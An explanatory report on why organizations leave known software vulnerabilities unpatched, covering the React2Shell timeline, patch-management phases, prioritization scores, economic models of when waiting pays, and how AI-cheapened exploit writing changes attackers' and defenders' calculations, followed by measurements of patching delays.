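# Why Organizations Leave Known Vulnerabilities Unpatched, and How Cheaper AI Exploitation Changes the Decision

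## Known vulnerabilities, patches and the choice to wait

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break a security rule, for example by reading someone else's files or running commands on a server without a password. Vendors, the companies and volunteer projects that make software, fix these flaws by publishing patches. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and installing it is usually up to whoever runs the machine. Organizations often take weeks or months to install patches. According to figures from the telecom company Verizon, cited in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organizations in 2025 fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as already under attack, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

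An organization may leave a flaw unpatched because nobody has noticed it, or because a manager has weighed the risk and signed off on leaving it. That decision depends partly on a guess about how much effort an attacker would make, and AI models that write working attacks cheaply have put many of those guesses in doubt.

### The life of one vulnerability

The flaw nicknamed React2Shell went from discovery to mass attack in about a week, and its dates are unusually well documented. It was in the server-side part of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The server unpacked each incoming request before checking whether the sender was allowed to make it, so an attacker could hide commands in a request and have the server run them. The British security firm Socura points out that a login page gave no protection, because the commands ran before the login check.

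Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Meta, the company that created React, on November 29, 2025. Until that report it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that its vendor does not yet know about. Anyone else who had found it could have used it against every installation in the world, with no patch to stop them. On December 3 the React team and Vercel, which makes a popular framework on top of React, published patches and announced the flaw together. From that moment it was an n-day, a vulnerability that is already public. (For the four days in between it was strictly neither. Researchers report to vendors privately in order to create that interval.)

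The announcement carried the number CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public register that lists each disclosed vulnerability under its own identifier. The vendor or a security research organization usually assigns the identifier. The same number then identifies the flaw in a scanner's results, a news story and a hospital's spreadsheet.

An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain something. A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. The security researcher Timothée Chauvin concludes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that users who do not install a patch at once become vulnerable when it appears, even if nobody knew of the flaw before. Attackers began trying to exploit React2Shell within hours of its patch. Socura dates the first attempts on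 decoy servers in Amazon's cloud to the day of the patch, and Cybereason's *CVE-2025-55182* attributes the early activity to groups with links to the Chinese state. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that a public exploit was circulating after about 30 hours. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that the flaw was added to the official US list of vulnerabilities under attack on December 5, and that by then a ready-made module existed for Metasploit, a free attack toolkit.

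Installation, the last stage, has no single date. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and a given system having it installed, so it varies by server. It was zero days for a server updated on December 3 and nine days for one updated on December 12, and it is still open for those that remain unpatched. ThaiCERT's *React2Shell Vulnerability Crisis Escalates* (2025), a bulletin of December 12, reported that more than 165,000 internet addresses were at risk, with over half still unpatched, and that more than 50 organizations had already been compromised. In Japan, JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a victim that several attackers broke into at nearly the same time; one result was a defaced website.

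React2Shell is an extreme case because it was easy to exploit and gave attackers control of internet-facing servers. Attackers never exploit most published vulnerabilities, so waiting to patch can be a sensible policy.

### Five phases of patching

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) describes five phases of work from the vendor's announcement to the installed patch. In the paper's case study, an Australian state health agency paid an American multinational to patch the operating systems of its 1,500 servers. People from both organizations met every two weeks: server engineers, system administrators, a security advisor, a change manager, and the owners of systems such as the electronic medical records.

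The work starts with learning that a patch exists. The contractor had two days from release to download new patches, and it sent the agency a list. Many vendors help by publishing on a fixed day each month, "Patch Tuesday". Someone then checks which machines have the flaw, and the security team ranks the patches by their published severity and its own view of the risk. The agency wanted this scanning and prioritizing finished within a week of release. High-risk patches were to go out within 48 hours, while the rest waited for the monthly round.

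Engineers spent the second week testing patches, looking for anything a patch needed beforehand, such as a changed setting or a preparatory package, and for conflicts with other software. They then had until the end of the fourth week to deploy the patches, which meant installing each one and restarting the machine, usually within a four-hour "patch window". Restarting interrupted service, so management had to approve the monthly schedule and the hospitals had to agree to the hours. Finally, the engineers rescanned the machines, read the logs and asked the hospitals whether anything had stopped working. These checks mattered because an installed patch can have no effect if nobody restarts the server.

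Other organizations split the work differently, and in a small firm one administrator may do all of it. Part of the patch gap is built into the timetable. A routine patch that met every deadline could still be installed four weeks after release, and even the 48-hour emergency track was slower than the first public exploit for React2Shell.

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, suggests installing each patch first on a few machines whose failure would do little harm, then on the rest. In an emergency, that trial might last a few minutes to a few hours.

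### Why nobody patches everything at once

The most obvious reason organizations leave known vulnerabilities unpatched is volume. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset that the research group Epoch AI builds from public CVE records, lists about 48,000 new vulnerabilities for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 through December 5. November 2026 had 17,223, up from 3,009 in November 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that FIRST, the international association of security response teams, raised its 2026 forecast to roughly 66,000 in the middle of the year. The count passed that figure in September.

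These numbers reflect changes in reporting as well as in the number of flaws. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed almost all of the excess in the first four months to two organizations that had begun to report far more. The later growth is broader. Epoch AI notes a large jump around April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own, but the timing alone does not show that the model caused the jump. The cause makes little difference to the people who patch, since each new record that matches their software adds to their list.

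An organization runs only some of the software in the register, but it runs many copies of that software, so one vulnerability on 1,500 servers means 1,500 instances to fix. If each of those servers lacked twenty patches, the backlog would be 30,000. Chauvin considers backlogs of tens of thousands of instances common.

Souppaya and Scarfone list other common reasons a patch may have to wait: the next scheduled outage is weeks away, another program needs an update first, or the manufacturer of safety-critical equipment must test and certify the change, and a customer who installs it without that certification may lose the warranty. They also describe a trade-off that scheduling can't remove. Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time but raises the chance of breaking something. Testing it first lowers that chance, but gives attackers more time, takes up staff time, and may still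 miss the problem. Putting off small patches can also cause trouble later, because an emergency patch sometimes works only if the earlier ones are installed.

### Severity, forecast and the record of attacks

The oldest common way to decide which flaws to patch first is by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how complex the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs beforehand. Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical; React2Shell got 10.0. But the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example of a 9.8 in an obscure program that nobody bothers to attack, which is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs use daily. High scores are also too common to narrow the list much. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*,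 a rule of fixing everything from 7.0 up covers more than half of all published vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's counts for 2025 give a lower share, about 41 percent, but that is still nearly 20,000 flaws in a year.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days and gives its percentile among all scored vulnerabilities. GitHub (2024) uses the example of a flaw with a 90.5 percent chance of exploitation, at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95 percent of vulnerabilities are less likely to be attacked. The fifth version, from June 2026, covers all of the more than 318,000 CVEs published by then. Empirical Security, which helps build the model, scored its ranking at 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Although this is the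 builder's own test, the score is far above guessing. The forecast has two limits for anyone deciding whether to wait. It covers attacks anywhere in the world rather than on a particular server, and it looks 30 days ahead, while organizations accept risks for a year or longer.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog once it has evidence of attacks, so an entry comes after the first attacks, as it did with React2Shell. Chauvin notes that the catalog gained about 240 entries in 2025, against about 4,000 vulnerabilities with a critical score. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of around 12,000 vulnerabilities being exploited every month, which suggests that the catalog is far from complete. A listing is therefore a strong reason to patch quickly, but the lack of one is only a weak reason to wait.

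In June 2026 CISA (2026) stopped treating the KEV catalog as sufficient by itself. Its new directive sets federal agencies' patching deadlines using four yes-or-no questions: whether the vulnerability is in the catalog, whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives total control. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until December 7, 2026. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell under a three-day deadline and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade.

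### Fix, shield, accept or retire

An organization that knows of a vulnerability can install the patch, add a compensating control, accept the risk and change nothing, or retire the system. A compensating control makes the flaw harder to reach or use, for example by adding a firewall rule or taking the system off the internet. Souppaya and Scarfone classify both patching and compensating controls as mitigation, and add another response, transferring the risk, for instance through insurance, which pays for some of the damage but leaves the flaw in place.

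CISA's deadlines give a rough official estimate of how much extra patching time an organization gains from one compensating control, keeping the system off the internet. The table, from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, compares the deadlines for the same flaw on systems that are and aren't reachable from the internet.

| Vulnerability | Reachable from the internet | Not reachable |
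|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not automatable, total control | 14 days | Next system upgrade |
| Not in KEV, automatable, total control | 3 days | 60 days |
| In KEV, not automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| In KEV, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Disconnecting the system buys weeks in most rows and nothing in the last, where a flaw like React2Shell would fall.

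Acceptance needs more care than the other responses because it is also what happens when nobody does anything. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that an organization accepts the risk of its software by default when it runs it. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) likewise distinguishes explicitly deciding against a patch from deciding through inaction, so an unpatched server could be the result of either.

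An organization may not have noticed a vulnerability because its inventory omits the affected server or its scanner has no entry for the flaw. On October 5, 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were public but had no record in the official list, so tools that read only that list miss them. Or somebody may have seen the flaw, ranked it and put it behind other work. Or someone with authority may have made a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision to leave the vulnerability in place, ideally with a reason, a compensating control and a review date.

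An attacker scanning the internet cannot tell whether a flaw remains because the organization forgot the server, accepted the risk, or ranked the fix low. Statistics like "over half still unpatched" don't separate these cases either. They need different remedies, because a better inventory won't fix a flaw that a manager has knowingly accepted, and reviewing signed acceptances won't find a forgotten server. The cases also overlap in practice, since a low-priority fix that nobody gets to is in effect a risk accepted without anyone's approval.

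### Three candidate constraints

Most explanations for the delay concern labor, compatibility or incentives. The labor explanation is that organizations have too few skilled people to find, test and install all the patches they need. Compatibility is a problem because a patch may break something that depends on the old version, or the system may be too old to patch at all. Incentives also favor waiting, because the people who decide whether to patch face the downtime now, while the loss from an attack is uncertain, comes later and often falls on someone else.

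All three obstacles can be present in the same hospital, so finding each of them proves little. It is more useful to identify the binding constraint, the only obstacle whose removal would shorten patching time. For example, if a hospital will not allow a restart before the weekend, adding a second engineer on Tuesday will not get the patch installed sooner.

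## Economic models of when waiting to patch pays

An organization that has a patch ready can install it now or come back to the question in a month. Waiting pays as long as the month's saving is larger than the damage the organization should expect from attackers in the same month:

saving from waiting > hazard × loss

The hazard is the chance per month that someone compromises this system through this flaw. The loss is what a compromise would cost the organization in cleanup, lost business, fines or ransom.

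The saving from waiting is easy to overestimate, because delay postpones most of the cost of a patch rather than removing it. A two-hour job still takes an engineer two hours a month later. Waiting does save money if one planned restart can serve for several patches, or if the work moves from overtime to ordinary hours. It also gives other customers time to run into a fault in the patch, which the vendor may then correct. If the system is about to be retired, the organization may never need to patch it.

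Dividing both sides by the loss gives the threshold hazard:

threshold hazard = saving ÷ loss

Waiting pays only when the chance of compromise is below the threshold. If a month's delay saves $500 and a compromise would cost $200,000, the threshold is 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent over a year. If a compromise would cost only $5,000, the threshold is 10 percent a month, and very few flaws would justify any hurry.

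In this rule, labor and compatibility affect the saving from waiting, because scarce engineers and fragile software make a patch expensive to install today. Incentives affect the loss, because the person deciding may count only part of it.

The hazard is hard to estimate because an EPSS forecast is not specific to any one server. For a flaw with a 5 percent forecast, a manager might guess that attackers would reach the server one time in ten and succeed half the time. That makes the hazard 0.25 percent, exactly the threshold in the first example. The last two numbers are guesses, and doubling either one changes the decision.

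Both sides of the rule also change over time. The saving from waiting shrinks as faults in the patch come to light, and the hazard jumps when somebody publishes an exploit. An organization would have to redo the calculation every month, but a risk acceptance with an annual review keeps the same decision in place for a year.

### Ten days or thirty

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, set two risks against each other: that the patch is faulty, and that attackers break in before it is installed. In their model an administrator should patch at the earliest time *t* when

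p_fail(*t*) × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ p_breach(*t*) × cost of a breach

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch will turn out to be bad, which falls with time as other people try it. The chance of a breach, p_breach, rises as attack tools spread. Because vendors were making installation easier, the model then sets the cost of installation to zero. If a breach costs *C* times as much as a bad patch, the rule simplifies to p_fail(*t*) ≤ *C* × p_breach(*t*).

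To measure p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had a patch to judge. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18 percent. The median time for a problem to come to light was 17.5 days, the mean was 64 days and the longest was 500. In 16 of the 20 cases, the vendor released a corrected patch when it announced the problem, so an administrator who had waited could install the corrected version directly. Three of the corrected patches were also faulty. The curve of resolved problems bent at about 10 and 30 days after release, and they recommended patching at one of those two points.

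Their counts also give a rough threshold for how likely a breach had to be, in that period, before patching immediately was better than waiting. An administrator who installed every patch on the first day would have installed a bad one 18 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for one who waited 17.5 days. Waiting therefore saved, on average, 9 percent of the cost of a bad patch. If a breach cost the same as a bad patch, waiting was better unless the chance of a breach during the wait was above 9 percent. If a breach cost twenty times as much, the threshold fell to about 0.45 percent.

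The recommendation to wait 10 or 30 days is weaker than the data behind it because it considers only the risk of a bad patch, not the risk of a breach. Beattie and colleagues could not find a general figure for p_breach, because many victims never reported attacks and nobody knew how many machines were vulnerable, so they told administrators to estimate it locally. The one indication they had favored patching sooner, since deliberately exposed machines with months-old flaws could be compromised within a few days. The 10 and 30 days reflect how fast vendors found mistakes in their own patches around 2000, and would have been far too long a wait for React2Shell.

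The paper also makes an error in placing the best time to patch where the two risk curves cross, because total risk is not generally lowest there. Total expected cost is lowest when one more day of waiting reduces the expected damage from a faulty patch by as much as it increases the expected damage from a breach, which is the monthly rule above applied by the day. Some patch faults took more than a year to surface, so p_fail stays above zero for a long time, and the curves can cross weeks after further waiting has begun to raise the total expected cost.

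Still, the paper's main claim holds up well: an administrator who delays may be making a rational choice, and telling him to be more diligent won't change the trade-off he faces. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it. Waiting helps only because other people install the patch first and find its faults.

### Costs that fall on others

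When an organization patches on the first day, everyone else can learn from any problems the patch causes. An organization that never patches may give attackers a machine from which to reach everyone else. *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) models this second effect, which economists call a negative externality, meaning a harm that one party's choice causes others and that the party has no reason to consider.

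*Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) models an unpatched user's chance of being hit as π × *u*, where π is the chance that an attack appears at all and *u* is the share of users who remain unpatched. The model also includes a risk that does not depend on *u*, such as an attack aimed at one company. The π × *u* term fits attacks that spread from machine to machine. The ransomware WannaCry struck more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries in 2017, two months after Microsoft released the patch. A month after WannaCry, NotPetya spread through the same flaw and cost the shipping company Maersk $200 million to $300 million.

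A small example shows how far private patching decisions fall short of what is best for all firms. Suppose 1,000 firms run the same program and patching costs each $1,000, which is about what August and colleagues give as the usual cost per server. The chance of an attack is 5 percent, an attack hits each unpatched firm with a probability equal to the share of firms still unpatched, and a firm that is hit loses $50,000. Firms will patch until the expected loss from staying unpatched falls to $1,000, which happens when 400 are left unpatched (5 percent × 0.4 × $50,000 = $1,000). None of the 400 gains by patching at that point. But if one did patch, the expected loss of each of the other 399 would fall by $2.50, or almost $1,000 in total. Each of the 400 therefore forgoes a $1,000 patch that would be worth almost $2,000 to the group.

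In this example the combined cost of patches and attacks is lowest, at $900,000, when 200 firms stay unpatched. With 400 unpatched, it is $1,000,000. The externality therefore leaves twice as many firms unpatched as would minimize the combined cost. Some firms should still not patch, because the last 200 patches would cost more than the losses they prevent.

August and Tunca compared four policies: leaving users alone, making patching mandatory, paying users a rebate for patching, and taxing use of the software. For commercial software, the rebate is best when both the risk and the cost of patching are high, and leaving users alone is best when either is low. For free software, the tax is usually best, but the rebate is better when cost and risk are both low. Mandatory patching is not the best policy in any of these cases. If patching is expensive, forcing it on users who get little value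 from the software wastes money, as August and colleagues also point out. They propose charging customers for the right to refuse automatic updates and giving a discount to those who give up that right. As an example of the losses automatic updates can cause, they cite QuadrigaCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost $14 million because its system for moving funds was incompatible with an update it had not tested properly.

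The defender's rule leaves out the vendor, which decides when patches come out and how many arrive together. *Security Patch Management* (Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Jun Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that chooses how often to release patches and a customer firm that then chooses how often to install them. The vendor pays for each release and the firm pays for each round of updating, while damage builds up between rounds. Total cost, including damage, is lowest when the firm updates every time the vendor releases. If each chooses for itself, this may not happen, because a firm that finds each round expensive will skip some.

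The paper then considers having the vendor either pay part of the firm's patching costs or accept liability for part of the damage from attacks. Sharing the patching costs can align the cycles and achieve the lowest total cost. Liability alone can do this only if the cycles already match, and the paper advises against combining the two measures. A firm that expects the vendor to cover part of the damage has less to lose by skipping a round of patching, whereas help with the patching costs gives it less reason to skip. Liability also doesn't reduce the cost of the work, so it doesn't help when that is the constraint, among the three in the previous section, that keeps a firm from patching.

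### The attacker's calculation

So far the hazard has been a number that the defender looks up or guesses. In fact it depends on whether anyone finds the attack worth making. An attack pays when

chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attack

The smallest target worth attacking is one whose value to the attacker equals the cost of the attack divided by its chance of success. That value is what the attacker can get out of the victim, which may be much less than the victim loses. If an attack costs $10,000 and has a 20 percent chance of success, the target must be worth at least $50,000. If the cost falls to $500, a target worth $2,500 is enough. An organization that correctly accepted a risk because it was too small to interest attackers may therefore become worth attacking when the cost falls.

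Most attackers, however, don't pay for a new exploit each time. Once written, an exploit works against every system with the same flaw, so attackers spread its cost over all of them. The table keeps the 20 percent chance of success and sets the cost of trying one more system to zero.

| Systems with the flaw | Smallest worthwhile target, exploit costs $10,000 | Smallest worthwhile target, exploit costs $500 |
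|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| 20 | $2,500 | $125 |
| 1,000 | $50 | $2.50 |

Before AI made exploits cheaper, popular software was already worth attacking, but rarely used software was not, which protected its users even if they maintained it badly. Cutting the cost of an exploit by a factor of twenty has the same effect on whether an attack is profitable as multiplying the number of users by twenty.

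There is evidence that attackers do economize in this way. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, worked out how long a criminal who attacks in bulk should keep using an old exploit before paying for a new one. Their answer is

*T* = (1/δ) × ln[ *C*/*r* − (δ/(λ + δ)) × *M* ]

*C* is the cost of the new exploit and *r* is the revenue from one compromised machine, so *C*/*r* is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to cover that cost. *M* is the number of machines that the new exploit would open and the old one does not. Owners patch at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. The attacker waits longer to write a new exploit if it is expensive, and less time if it would open many new machines. Two flaws in the same version of a program open the same machines, so *M* is zero and the attacker has little reason to write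 a second exploit. If *C* falls to zero, the model's attacker becomes the one most security standards assume, who will use any flaw that exists.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on Symantec antivirus records, extracted in 2013, that covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines and found that the second attack usually used the same flaw as the first. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent of the pairs still used the same exploit. Attackers seldom targeted two different flaws in one version of a program, although for server software the difference could have been due to chance.

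The clearest exception was in Internet Explorer 7, where attackers exploited two flaws in the same version. The second exploit was the first one's code, rearranged and with the variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make. One pair of flaws proves little, but it is the closest these data come to a test of whether attackers will exploit a second flaw when doing so is easy.

The paper offers rival explanations that would produce the same records. Perhaps only a handful of people could write working exploits, or criminals had trouble finding suppliers for the parts. The difference matters less for the effect of AI, because a model that writes exploits would ease a shortage of skill as well as lower a high price. The bigger worries are that the data is old and that the regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked.

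One piece of their advice no longer holds up well. They suggest that a defender might do better to block the one exploit in circulation with a network filter than to update the program, since attackers operating at scale will probably leave the program's other flaws alone. That works while a second exploit is expensive to develop. Many organizations with legacy systems have relied on similar filters as a compensating control.

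### What happens when the fixed cost goes

Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would change the rows of the table that used to be safe. A device or application with a few hundred users is often poorly protected and cheap to attack, but a human attacker could not earn enough from it to justify the time. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, list the costs of taking the program apart to see how it works, building the exploit, and checking that it runs. These costs are nearly the same for ten users as for ten million. AI agents lower all of them and can try thousands of targets at little extra cost, so an attacker can profit even if most attempts fail.

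Zhuo and colleagues add that a neglected system may be worth more to an attacker than it looks. An attacker who gets into an old embedded device or a forgotten web service can use it to reach more sensitive parts of the network, so its value to the attacker is the value of whatever it connects to. A manager who estimates the loss only from the data on the old machine will underestimate it.

The argument also implies a smaller externality between unpatched users. In the model of August and colleagues, part of an unpatched user's risk comes from the number of other unpatched users, partly because a larger number gives attackers a better return on their investment. Without that investment, the number matters less. Users of rare software are no longer protected by being few, so patching becomes worth more to each of them whatever the others do. The externality remains for worms, which need many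 unpatched users in order to spread.

As exploits get cheaper, the remaining costs determine how small a target is still worth attacking. In the table, each additional victim costs the attacker nothing, but someone still has to turn access into money. If that costs $200 per attempt and has a 20 percent chance of success, attacking a target worth less than $1,000 is unprofitable on average, even if the exploit is free.

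Attackers can also get in without exploiting a vulnerability. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that cheaper bug discovery does not directly make attackers stronger, because attackers take the cheapest reliable route to their goal. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 22 percent of breaches began with stolen credentials, 20 percent with exploited vulnerabilities and 16 percent with phishing. They also cite the security firm VulnCheck, which by the end of 2025 could confirm attacks on only about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities published that year. An attacker who can buy a working password for less than an exploit will buy the password, and the flaw stays unused even though exploiting it would have been profitable.

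This is a good reason not to multiply every hazard by twenty when exploits become twenty times cheaper, but it applies more strongly to zero-days than to known vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues list known vulnerabilities among the cheap routes that attackers choose over writing something new. If AI makes an exploit for a published flaw as cheap as a stolen password, some of those attackers will turn to unpatched systems. The participation condition gives the point at which an attack becomes commercially viable. The hazard also depends on how many attackers there are and what else they could be doing, which only records of attacks can show.

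### Whether organizations do the sum

In all the models, patching is a choice somebody makes by comparing costs. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024), in *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, point out that hardly anyone had checked whether this is true. They used the Internet Archive's copies of websites to track which version of Apache, a free web server program, more than 150,000 medium and large American organizations ran between 2000 and 2018, and when each one updated.

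If organizations weigh each patch, they should install cheap patches sooner than expensive ones, and they do. Organizations installed small updates and pure security fixes sooner than large updates that changed many things at once. Factors tied to the cost of updating, such as whether a cloud provider hosted the server, explained more of their updating behavior than the value at stake did. This is the best evidence for the models, and it fits the labor and compatibility explanations.

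The models also predict that organizations with more to lose will patch sooner, but sites with heavy traffic, and sites that earned money from visitors, were more likely to be running vulnerable versions. One possible explanation is that a busy site also loses more if patching causes an outage, so the saving from waiting rises with the loss from an attack and the threshold for patching stays about the same. Busy sites may also have had firewalls that the archived pages don't reveal. Both explanations are possible, but if the models can account for either faster or slower patching at these sites, this result gives them little support.

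The finding that firms barely respond to how severe a flaw is provides only weak evidence against the models, because severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers use, and a careful firm might reasonably ignore them. A fairer test would be to follow the same organizations through an event that clearly raises the risk of attack, such as the release of a working exploit or an entry in the KEV catalog, and see whether they patch sooner. If they kept to their usual date when the danger had risen tenfold and the cost of patching had not changed, it would be hard to argue that they were weighing the two.

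Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found instead that patching is mostly a matter of habit. Some organizations keep up to date year after year while others let vulnerabilities pile up, and industry, location and website features explain little of the difference. Habit can be sensible. With a backlog of 30,000 instances, thinking about each for five minutes would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work. A firm that settles on monthly patching may have chosen well for the threat it expected at the time. But a fixed routine doesn't adjust when exploits become cheaper, so the organization keeps patching at the same pace until someone reconsiders the schedule.

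## Measurements of how long known vulnerabilities stay open

The Apache study that found organizations patch largely by habit also found that 57 percent of them used software with severe vulnerabilities even though a secure version was available (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 2024). Newer measurements by security companies and a credit-rating agency put the typical delay anywhere from nine days to more than three months. These estimates differ mostly because they count the delay differently.

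### Eighteen years of Apache servers

A web server sends a few lines about itself with each page, often including the name and version of the server program, such as "Apache 1.3.6". The Internet Archive saved these lines along with the pages, so a copy saved in 2004 can show which version of Apache the site was running at the time.

Murciano-Goroff and colleagues used a commercial database of US organizations with a website and at least 50 employees. They looked up each site in the archive month by month and checked its Apache version against public lists of the flaws in every release. That gave them close to 5 million monthly observations of 150,854 organizations. The archive had also stored each server's internet address, which let them tell whether it was running in Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud.

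The archive did not visit every site every month, and a long gap between visits could hide an update or make its date uncertain. Apache released a new minor version about every four and a half months, so the researchers kept only sites that the archive had visited at least every three months on average, and dropped observations followed by a gap of more than four and a half months. That left 70,092 organizations. The researchers identified updates by changes in the version number from one visit to the next.

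NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary of the paper, reports that in an average month 68 percent of the organizations had a known severe vulnerability. Of all the organizations, 57 percent could have removed it by updating, and 11 percent had no update to install yet. In October 2004, nearly every Apache server in the sample had a publicly known severe flaw. An earlier version of the paper examined 15 updates that fixed severe flaws and found that about 76 percent of the organizations that needed one had not installed it after six months.

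The number of Apache patches cannot explain this. Apache had 28 severe vulnerabilities in the whole period, so an organization that updated only for those would have updated Apache once or twice a year, although its administrators also had many other programs to look after.

The 57 percent is probably somewhat too high. Companies that distribute Linux, such as Red Hat, often copy a security fix into an old version of a program without changing the version number, so a patched server can look years out of date. Other servers hide their version. Netcraft's *Are there really lots of vulnerable Apache web servers?* describes how a surveying company can often infer a hidden version from a server's behavior, but that requires a live server, and the archive kept only what servers reported. Comparisons between kinds of organizations are more reliable than the overall figure, as long as the errors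 are about equally common in each.

### Cost predicts patching better than danger

Organizations whose sites ran in the cloud were 11 to 20 percent less likely to have a severe flaw they could have fixed, according to NBER. Organizations that outsourced their IT were also less likely to have one, as were new Apache users, who had probably just installed a recent version. Organizations preferred small releases to large ones, and they updated faster when a release fixed more severe flaws and more slowly when it also fixed lesser ones.

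Differences by industry and traffic were smaller. Finance organizations were about 3 percentage points more likely than others to have fixable severe flaws and healthcare organizations about 2 points less likely, with no consistent pattern. Busy sites were about 5 points more likely to have them. Organizations in a state or industry that had recently suffered a data breach were not consistently better patched. If managers were comparing the saving from waiting with hazard × loss, a warning as vivid as a breach at a neighbor or competitor should have raised their estimate of the hazard and shortened the wait.

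The effect of release size fits compatibility concerns slightly better than a shortage of labor. Installing a new minor version of Apache takes about as long whether it contains one change or ten, but each extra change could break the site. An administrator who was too busy to install anything would put off small and large releases alike. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues also found that technically complex websites updated more slowly, which fits the compatibility explanation too. But testing for breakage takes labor, so this evidence doesn't fully separate the two obstacles.

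The cloud result is harder to interpret because an organization that moves its site to the cloud usually has to reinstall the server program, so it resembles a new Apache user whatever the cloud company does for it. Renting cloud machines also doesn't guarantee that patches arrive. UMIACS's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and Google found critical fixes stuck in the chain of suppliers whose software makes up modern cloud systems.

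The lasting, unexplained differences between organizations could come from a manager who never approves a restart, a chronically understaffed IT department, or an old application that works only with one version of Apache. These are problems of incentives, labor and compatibility, but all of them would look like habit in a series of version numbers. The version data alone therefore don't establish that the cause is inattention, as Murciano-Goroff and colleagues call it when they suggest designing policy around it.

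Because users are slow to update, the researchers suggest that publishing less about the flaws an update fixes may be better for society. That made more sense when a skilled person needed days to work out a flaw from its patch. They also suggest releasing severe fixes separately from new features, which doesn't depend on secrecy and follows directly from what users did.

### Nine days, 43 days or 87

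The most widely cited recent figures come from Verizon's annual breach report. Organizations fully fixed 26 percent of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to fix them rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations, and the typical one had 16 of these vulnerabilities to fix, up from 11.

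Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners and supplied Verizon with over a billion records, finds a much shorter time in its own data. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a Qualys median of nine days from detection to closure, the same as before.

Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found longer times. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for the rest. Moody's published these figures in October 2026 using February data from Bitsight, which rates companies' security by examining their internet-facing systems from outside.

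| Data | What it measures | Clock starts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 | Full fix of a KEV vulnerability by an organization | Detection | 43 days |
| Qualys, 2025 | Closure of a KEV vulnerability | Detection | 9 days |
| Moody's and Bitsight, February 2026 | Patching of exploited vulnerabilities | Public disclosure | 87 days |
| Moody's and Bitsight, February 2026 | Patching of other vulnerabilities | Public disclosure | 107 days |

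The nine-day and 43-day figures probably differ because one measures the time to patch a machine and the other the time to fix a vulnerability on every machine. If a flaw affects 100 machines and an engineer patches 95 by day nine and the last on day 43, the typical machine took at most nine days, but the organization didn't finish fixing the vulnerability until day 43. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, so the longer figure is more relevant to whether somebody can get in.

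### How unfixed flaws disappear from a median

A median time to patch calculated only from completed fixes leaves out vulnerabilities that are still open. These include the worst cases, so the median makes patching look faster than it is.

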